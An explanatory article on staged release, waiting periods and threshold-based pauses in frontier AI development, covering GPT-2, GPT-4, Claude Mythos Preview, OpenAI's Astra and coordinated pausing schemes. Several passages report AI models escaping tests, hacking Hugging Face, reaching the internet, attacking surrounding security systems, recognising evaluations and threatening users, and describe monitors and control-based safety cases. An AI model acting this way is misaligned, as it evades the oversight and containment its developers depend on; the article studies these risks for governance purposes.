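# Separating Safety Work from Capability Work in Time: Staged Release, Waiting Periods and Pauses in AI Development

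## What it means to separate safety and capability work in time

Capability work makes large AI models able to do more, and safety work keeps them from causing harm. Companies that build these models have mostly done both at once, each at its own pace. A number of proposals would instead have a company, an industry or a country pause capability work or a model's release until safety work had caught up. In a mild version, a company studies a model for some months before releasing it in full, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. In a strict version, every developer stops training more powerful models for a while, as proposed in a 2023 open letter.

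Most of these proposals concern frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability level of their time. They respond to the worry that safety work is falling behind capability work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. One remedy is to spend more on safety. Another is sequencing, and its basic tool is the hold point, a point in a model's development or release that nobody may pass until a condition is met or a set time has elapsed.

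### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying principle "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), though Nielsen (2024) notes that the concept is older. Bostrom argues that probably nobody can prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal to humanity. People can, however, influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps which arrives first. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before biological weapons, and working defences against nanotechnology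 should come before many independent powers can attack with it.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* lists superintelligence (AI far beyond human level) among the technologies worth developing early. It argues that superintelligence would help with other dangers, and that humanity must face the dangers of superintelligence itself at some point anyway. Arguments for using the principle to slow AI came later.

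Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the idea for people who fund and regulate research. They propose changing the "relative timing" of technologies by delaying those that raise risk and bringing forward those that defend against the risky ones, make them safer or replace them. The model case is low-emission energy, which reduces the harm of an older technology by replacing it. This approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and someone can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. In a forum post about the paper, they mention that they considered calling the principle "responsible innovation sequencing", which is close to what the AI proposals describe.

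### Two kinds of work on one model

The definitions matter more for AI than for Bostrom's examples. Safety work and capability work in AI often concern the same model, and sometimes the same training run, whereas a vaccine and a pathogen are separate things that different people usually make.

Capability work is research and training meant to make AI models able to do more. Safety work is research, testing and protection meant to keep models from causing harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* draws its line in much the same place, limiting itself to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It sorts that research into four areas:

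- assessing risk
- building systems that behave as specified
- controlling them once they exist, by monitoring and intervening
- preparing society for the failures that get through

Alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, belongs mainly to the second area.

Techniques described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by 29 governments, show how far the definitions apply. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is capability work, because it makes a model better at mathematics and programming by rewarding correct answers to problems in those subjects. A filter outside the model that blocks harmful requests or answers is safety work, because it adds nothing to what the model can do.

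Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify as safety or capability work. People judge the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) treats it as an alignment step, because OpenAI used it to remove harmful behaviour from its models. But people also prefer helpful answers, so the same training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant worth paying for. A company ordered to halt capability work but continue safety work would have to decide whether to continue this training, and could defend either choice.

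The definitions are based on the work's purpose, which can differ from its results. For example, leaving research on pathogens out of the training data is a safety measure, but it probably also makes the model worse at biology.

### The life of a frontier model

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful example because Anthropic held it back twice and documented how. Most of what follows comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on testing that accompanied the model.

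In the first, research phase of a model's development, the developer chooses its design, data and computing budget. Ee and colleagues recommend that developers also use this phase to write down, where possible, the safety requirements the finished model must meet at later go/no-go decisions, and to let outside experts review the plan.

Pretraining comes next and takes the most computing power. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips train the model on an enormous quantity of text and other data for weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in a particular way. Post-training then makes the base model usable. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wanted an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in its published "constitution".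 Anthropic saved snapshots throughout training and also kept variants, including a "helpful only" version without safeguards. "The model" at this stage is therefore several versions, and a hold point stops whichever version has reached it.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often starts long before the public hears of it. Anthropic had usually let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked strong enough in training that the company worried about damage to its own systems, so for the first time it delayed internal use. For 24 hours, only a small testing group had access, and the model could not run in the company's coding tools. A team from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real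 coding requests, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Research leaders reviewed the findings, and internal use began on 24 February.

Anthropic acknowledges that the check was coarse. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Part of the difficulty seems inherent in a hold, because rare failures show up across many users and kinds of task, and a hold keeps most users and tasks away.

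Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. It limited the release because the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

The public waited nine weeks and then got a successor to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June as a "Mythos-class" model that it said it had made safe for general use. When a request touches certain risky subjects, a weaker model answers instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, as an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

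Developers upgrade models after release, and the upgrades can add new abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced the next pair in September, again one model with two levels of safeguards. Ee and colleagues point out that improvements and new uses after release can create risks that no earlier assessment covered, which is a reason to consider another hold when an upgrade is large.

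A hold point can go at the end of any of these stages. What differs is how much carries on behind it.

| Stage just finished | What a hold here delays | What can continue meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The large training run | Research itself; use of existing models |
| Pretraining | Turning the base model into a usable one | Research; other training runs |
| Post-training | All ordinary use, including by the company's own staff | Testing; work on other models |
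| Internal deployment | Access for anyone outside | Use of the model in the company's own research |
| Limited release | Access for the public | Use by staff and partners; training of successors |
| General release | The next upgrade | Public use of the current version |

The table simplifies the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the steps often overlap, and *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes safety engineering as a loop of assessing risks, choosing protections, perhaps changing the product, and assessing again, which continues after the product is on the market. Still, the last column is important for the proposals. While Mythos Preview was with its partners, Anthropic was developing the next generation of models and their safeguards. That hold delayed the use of a model without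 interrupting capability work, a distinction that many arguments over "slowing down" miss.

### What ends a hold

Proposals also differ in what has to happen before work may go on, and there are three basic conditions.

Proposals for a fixed waiting period after training require only that time pass. Anyone can check compliance from the dates, but the wait doesn't make a model safer unless someone uses it to do safety work.

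The developer may have to meet a test before a hold ends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes similar risk thresholds: if an assessment finds that a system could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, that may count as an unacceptable risk and call for specific action. Unlike a fixed waiting period, a test ties the length of the hold to the state of the model, but the hold is then only as good as the test. A model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested would still pass. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was registering that it might be under test. The company thought the rate was low enough to trust its overall picture.

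The next step may instead require approval from an authority, such as a company's own leadership, an outside body or a government. That authority may still be able to refuse after release. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June because the government lifted them, not because a set period had expired, and access returned the next day.

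Gipiškis and colleagues give one reason to involve an authority even when there are good tests. A test can measure a risk, but deciding whether to accept it takes moral as well as technical judgement. In their reading of the EU's AI Act, the moral judgement should not be left to the safety engineers or their managers alone, and should draw on what society as a whole finds acceptable.

In practice, holds combine these conditions. The hold on Mythos Preview had a 24-hour window, a set of tests and a sign-off by research leaders, and the conditions interfered with one another. Anthropic concluded afterwards that the short window had encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

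### Five assumptions

Whether a hold makes anyone safer depends on facts about AI development and the people doing it. Each proposal relies on at least one of the assumptions below, and usually several, but few rely on all of them. For example, a fixed waiting period does not require anyone to judge when the danger has passed, and a hold on public release does not require anyone to separate safety research from capability research.

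1. **Danger begins after the hold point.** The model does little serious harm in the stages that come before the stop.
2. **Someone can tell when it is safe to go on.** A developer, tester or regulator can distinguish a model that is ready from one that only looks ready.
3. **The time gained yields safety.** People use the wait to find and fix problems that they would otherwise have missed.
4. **People can tell the two kinds of work apart.** They can do so well enough to stop one while the other continues.
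5. **The wait survives competition.** Rivals wait too, or the developer that waits can afford to let them go ahead.

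## Releasing a model in stages

Staged release is the mildest of these proposals. The developer gives access to a new model in steps, by model size or by group of users, and studies the model between steps. The developer continues capability work throughout, so it gives up some sales and early feedback but none of its research.

The case for staging is that nobody can predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Testing before release catches the faults that testers think to look for, but others appear only in use. Those faults do less harm if the model has few users while its developer deals with them.

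Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations, someone notices the first case, and a repair takes ten days. With a million conversations a day, the company learns of the fault in about 15 minutes, but the model gives another 1,000 harmful answers before the repair. With 1,000 conversations a day, the company learns of the fault in about ten days and expects one more harmful answer before the repair. Having fewer users also slows discovery, so nearly all the benefit comes from fewer harmful answers between finding a fault and fixing it. Staging is therefore most useful for faults that take a long time to fix.

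People outside the company can also use the time. If a model can find flaws in other people's software, the software's owners have to fix them, and early access gives them a head start on attackers. Repairing the model wouldn't remove the danger, because a rival's model will probably have the same ability before long. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a broad survey of large AI models, reports that OpenAI had similar hopes for its first staged release, wanting to check for bias, prepare for misuse and let the public get used to large language models.

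### GPT-2 in 2019

That first staged release was of GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user types in. It wrote fluently enough that OpenAI worried people would use it for fake news articles, impersonation and spam. The company had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. It published the smallest version immediately and the other three over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) sets out the schedule.

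| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors and study bias |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report, and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report |

Four research organisations examined the 774-million version and the unreleased full model. Cornell University studied whether machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software can recognise GPT-2's text after someone retrains the model on a particular subject.

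Some early results were worrying. In its August follow-up, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a propagandist would work with the model.

By November the Cornell researchers had compared three sizes of the model. On a ten-point scale of credibility, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the post that announced the last stage, cited the small final increase as a reason to go ahead. Staging by size is most useful when, as here, the smaller versions provide a trend for judging the largest.

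The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model by training it further on their own writings. The researchers did this for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Detection also remained a problem. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a practical detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. For example, on a website with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones.

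OpenAI also watched public forums and found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no direct evidence that anyone had done so. Those people seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had died down by May. This is weak evidence of safety, since a competent government propaganda unit would be unlikely to plan its work on a public forum. For most of the period, OpenAI could also only observe what people did with the smaller versions.

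By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers followed OpenAI's example and held back their largest models. But the newsletter article *How to Share Dangerous AI* recounts that in August two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, rebuilt the full-size GPT-2 and published their version.

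OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model until 5 November, though it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. For more than two months, then, withholding the model kept almost nothing from a determined outsider. The nine-month staged release did produce several studies, a detector and a precedent. It is impossible to say whether it prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to cause much.

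### From model sizes to groups of users

OpenAI stopped releasing model weights with GPT-3, in June 2020. It ran the model on its own servers and let approved customers send requests over the internet, keeping a waiting list until November 2021. The policy researcher Toby Shevlane later named this arrangement "structured access". Customers use the model without having a copy, so the developer can watch for abuse, correct a fault for everyone at once, and cut off a customer or shut down the whole service. The developer can then stage a release by extending access from staff to outside testers, then to trusted partners, and finally to the public. It can also stage features, for example by letting early customers query a model but not retrain it.

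The company decides who belongs to each group, so independent testers who publish embarrassing results may fear losing early access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposes that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. The board might also pick a more varied group than a company would, and so uncover more of the ways people will use the model.

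Structured access works only while the weights remain private. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

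### GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI's best-known wait came before the public had any access to GPT-4, which the company released on 14 March 2023. It had been preparing the launch since early August 2022 and, according to the model's system card, spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated changes.

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risks and international security to attack GPT-4 and report what they found. It eventually recruited more than 50. The company used their reports to write new training examples, including ones that taught the model to refuse requests for help with dangerous chemicals. It also had GPT-4 grade answers against written rules on when to refuse, and used the grades as a reward in training. By OpenAI's measure, the finished model was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5,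 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

Another group of testers, the non-profit Alignment Research Center, checked whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to new computers without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But they tested earlier versions of the model than the one OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Both abilities are relevant to the task.

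The public also got access to GPT-4 before the waiting period ended, which suggests that a hold shared between companies lasts only until one of them releases the model. On 7 February 2023 OpenAI's partner Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot in its search engine Bing, and five weeks later it confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. The chatbot's replies included threats to some early users and a declaration of love to a journalist, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges.

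The system card cites the danger of a race between companies as one reason for the long preparation. Forecasters OpenAI consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that danger, but OpenAI released the model in March. The company has since relied on the opposite argument, that developers learn to make models safe by releasing them gradually and often.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

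Anthropic had a more specific reason for holding back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. The company argued, in the programmer Willison's (2026) summary, that the model was so good at hacking that the software industry needed time to prepare.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the web page for the restricted release, names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Eight weeks later, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

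The partners found flaws very quickly. By 22 May they and Anthropic had identified more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its first progress report, sets out. Fixing them went much more slowly. Figures exist for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain:

| Open-source findings by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
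| Findings that reviewers had confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Confirmed findings that reviewers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Findings reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 |
| Findings that maintainers had patched | 97 |

The first three numbers come from ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives the number reported and calculates that maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported vulnerabilities. The patch count excludes fixes the partners made to their own private code, so the overall patch rate may be higher.

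In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier also finds it odd that almost none of the flaws have been patched, and objects that Anthropic has not released the details that would let others check. If Schneier is right about other models, attackers may already have had similar help, and holding back Mythos gained less time than Anthropic believed.

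Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck is now how fast people can verify, report and repair flaws, rather than how fast they can find them. Defenders have until someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards meant to block hacking, such as those in Fable 5, so they have more time for this work than the partners' nine-week head start on the public suggests. Anthropic estimated on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The partners' early start helps if they use all of that time.

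The timing of Fable 5 raises a different doubt. In the same announcement of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would require highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how fast the company had moved from calling existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. Part of the explanation may be that Fable 5 passes risky requests to a weaker model, so the developer doesn't have to distinguish good uses from bad ones very precisely. This method also diverted some harmless requests. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced such false alarms.

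The temporary stage has since become a standing division of users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November 2026 model of that name is open only to organisations that pass one of two vetting programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Everyone else gets the safeguarded version, Fable 5.2. Under this system, the most dangerous abilities may never reach the last stage, general release.

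### Anthropic's hold on general releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the release of new frontier models to the general public. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests and answers, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He also says that the pause has delayed some launches.

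The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks, separate from the hold on releases. Johnson describes it as a delay to a model's release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it applies to training the next-generation model, and that Anthropic wants the time to work on alignment and make the weights harder to steal. Nolan's account fits better with the passage Johnson quotes, which ties the hold on releases to the quality of the classifiers and does not specify its length.

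This kind of hold avoids one weakness of GPT-2's timetable because it ends when a particular defence is good enough. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. But Anthropic sets the standard, judges whether its classifiers meet it, and loses revenue every week that they do not. It has let outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, work inside the company with employee-like access, which should make a premature release harder to hide. They lack the independent say over access that the proposed release board would have.

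### Where staging falls short

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Anyone may have a copy, and users can strip out safeguards by further training. This was true at each stage of GPT-2's release. If the 774-million-parameter version had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have withheld the largest model but not recalled the one already out. Structured access lets a company reverse a mistaken release, as long as nobody steals or leaks the weights, but the company still can't undo what users have already done with the model's answers.

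Early users are also a poor sample of later ones. The organisations in Project Glasswing had to meet security requirements and wanted to protect their own systems, so their experience is weak evidence of how easily a criminal could get around the safeguards. Developers hire testers to act as attackers for this reason, but a few dozen experts have less time and are less varied than millions of users.

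Even a representative group can miss a rare fault. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 30,000 clean conversations, a model might still fail once in 10,000, which would mean 100 failures a day if it handled a million conversations daily.

Limiting early access to a small group also keeps many defenders waiting. About 200 organisations had places in Project Glasswing by June, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The first places mostly went to large companies, because a flaw in their software can affect enormous numbers of people. But these companies could already afford good security, and a small hospital supplier has to defend itself against the same attackers.

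Finally, vetting users protects against people with bad intentions, but it does much less if the model itself behaves badly. Staging by trust gives the version with the fewest safeguards to the most trusted organisations, which often run the most important systems. A careful engineer at a power company is unlikely to misuse Mythos, but a model that took harmful actions on its own could do more damage there than on a hobbyist's laptop. Early users may notice and report such behaviour, and Anthropic by default keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days to look for problems. But the developer's own staff normally have the model first, so Anthropic also restricts some models at that stage. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that the company limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

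## Stopping when a danger threshold is reached

Unlike staged release, a threshold policy can interrupt capability work, but only on a condition the developer has set in advance. The developer keeps building more capable models. If tests show that one has, or may have, a particular dangerous ability, the developer stops part of its work until its safeguards are adequate for that ability. It doesn't have to stop if the safeguards are ready first.

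This conditional position appeals to people who disagree about how close the danger is. Someone who expects AI to stay harmless for decades gives up little by agreeing to stop when a model can attack power grids, and someone who expects such a model next year gets a commitment to stop. *We're Not Ready*, an early forum post on these policies, puts the chance that AI will transform the world within a few years at more than 10% and expresses doubt that protections could be ready by then. Its author, given sole control, would have everyone pause now, but the post concentrates on proposals that make sense to people who reject those forecasts. Supporters also hope that voluntary promises will lead to laws, since a government can more easily bind a few holdouts than a whole industry.

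### One threshold, from definition to release

A threshold policy has to define a dangerous ability, test for it, match it with safeguards, and specify who decides. OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is a good example because Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical", the top level in its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

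OpenAI tested for this with both benchmarks and experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known software flaws into attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It took control of a computer through a file opened in the browser, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

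The rating still took judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" systems and the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had already tightened security on weaker evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it gave as its reason only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Acting on doubt is cautious because the developer must then show that a model falls short of the threshold before it can relax its precautions.

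The safeguards had to cover both criminal use of Astra and harmful actions that Astra takes by itself. To counter criminal use, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added filters, applied stricter rules to suspicious accounts and reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. In tests that try to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made ten attempts would still get past the refusals at least once about 60% of the time, if the attempts were independent. Protection therefore depends heavily on the filters and on how quickly OpenAI cuts off bad accounts.

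To prevent Astra itself from misbehaving, OpenAI used more alignment training and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop unauthorised activity. It also tested models by giving them very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. These protections have to be in place before release because a model can misbehave while its developer is still training it.

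OpenAI itself made the decision. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, but it gave none of them a veto. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

### The companies' policies

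Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 3, for example, covers models that make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or that show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic committed to testing a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, and to pausing training if the model reached a level before the matching protections were ready. In May 2025, it applied the Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic did not have to pause training because the protections were ready in time.

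OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The current version requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and during development as well for models rated Critical.

By 2025 twelve companies had such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In the paper's account of a sound framework, a company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then sets thresholds in pairs, so that if a measure of danger reaches one value, a measure of protection must reach another. If it can't, the company pauses.

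The actual frameworks fell well short of this. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every other company's best practices would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause, and left it unclear who had the final say. Outsiders can hardly tell when a company has broken a promise that vague. California's law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also encourage them to word those promises loosely.

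In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it moves the strict pairing of thresholds with protections into the recommendations. Anthropic would still delay development if it were ahead of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also began publishing regular reports on the risks from its models.

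One reason Anthropic gave was that pausing alone could let less careful developers take the lead. It also argued that tests had often failed to show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It added that a single company might be unable to provide the protections required at the highest levels, especially against theft by governments, and that governments had been slow to help. Of these problems, inconclusive testing is the most serious for threshold policies in general, because it would remain even if Anthropic had no rivals.

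### A pause that all developers share

An agreement among developers would deal with the worry about a lone pause. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a dangerous result at one company should stop work at the others too. The scheme has five steps:

1. **Test.** Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities. An outside organisation could write or run the tests, and a whistleblower programme could expose companies that skip them.
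2. **Stop.** If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use and holds back related research from publication.
3. **Tell the others.** The company informs its rivals directly, makes an announcement, or leaves this to an auditor that they share. The rivals then stop the same activities on their own similar models.
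4. **Investigate.** The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. **Resume.** Work starts again only when the safety thresholds are met.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange such a pause: public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, a single auditor for all of them, or a law. Any arrangement between companies may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products. An auditor who tells the other developers when a threshold has been reached could reduce this risk.

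Alaga and Schuett do not propose a danger threshold or a measure of when two models are "similar", which are the most difficult parts of the scheme to define. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous" abilities. But someone can agree with that statement and still think that no model in the next ten years will be dangerous enough to justify a pause.

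The second and fourth steps also conflict. The developer has to stop fine-tuning the failed model, including the training on human feedback described earlier, yet Alaga and Schuett list that same training among the ways to make the model safer. A workable version would have to allow training for a stated safety purpose, and someone would have to check that the purpose was genuine.

OpenAI's announcement of 7 August 2026 was close to what the third step requires. The company said publicly that its model might have a dangerous ability. Rivals could then have stopped similar work, but Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not.

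### OpenAI's August hold on Astra

OpenAI stopped some of its work four times between July and September 2026. Only the Astra hold of 7 August began because a model might have reached a capability threshold.

| What triggered the hold | What stopped | What went on | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Better isolation and monitoring; the large run restarted on 28 August |
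| On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra work that did meet them | Moving the work to more secure systems; release in early September |
| In September, a research model got onto the internet | Training and testing of the most capable models | Sales, including two newly launched models | New safeguards; training resumed on 1 October |
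| In September, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests | Its release, planned for October | Research on the same underlying model | OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

Astra did not carry out the Hugging Face attack, and no model that OpenAI had rated Critical took part in it. The company's thresholds therefore gave no warning of the most serious incident of the summer. OpenAI paused in response to real harm, which is a much worse signal to rely on than a test.

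On the other hand, the company used the time well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes. Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was trained or tested with tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that an alarm about a critical security boundary was false, they were expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so a company in a hurry would have been tempted to skip it.

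During the hold, OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems before it moved capability work. Neither kind could resume until it had been moved. A company can evidently sort its own projects into safety and capability work, though nobody outside OpenAI checked its classifications.

The hold on training did little to delay GPT-6 Astra itself. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued and that the largest training run on hold was for later versions of the model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 7 August that the company needed "a little longer" before general release. The rollout began about four weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

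Outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was for safety. Liu (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that some online commenters suspect companies might start citing safety whenever a training run goes badly. The published test results and the cost of the monitoring count against that explanation in Astra's case, but they don't show that OpenAI waited long enough.

### Anthropic's case for carrying on

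While OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them internet access. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause.

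Such an argument is close to a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Engineers have long used safety cases for facilities such as nuclear plants. Once a model has a dangerous ability, a threshold policy can require the developer to make a safety case for using the model before going on.

Safety cases for frontier models usually rest on one or more of these arguments:

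- **Inability:** the model can't cause the harm.
- **Control:** the model could cause harm, but monitoring and other protections would stop it.
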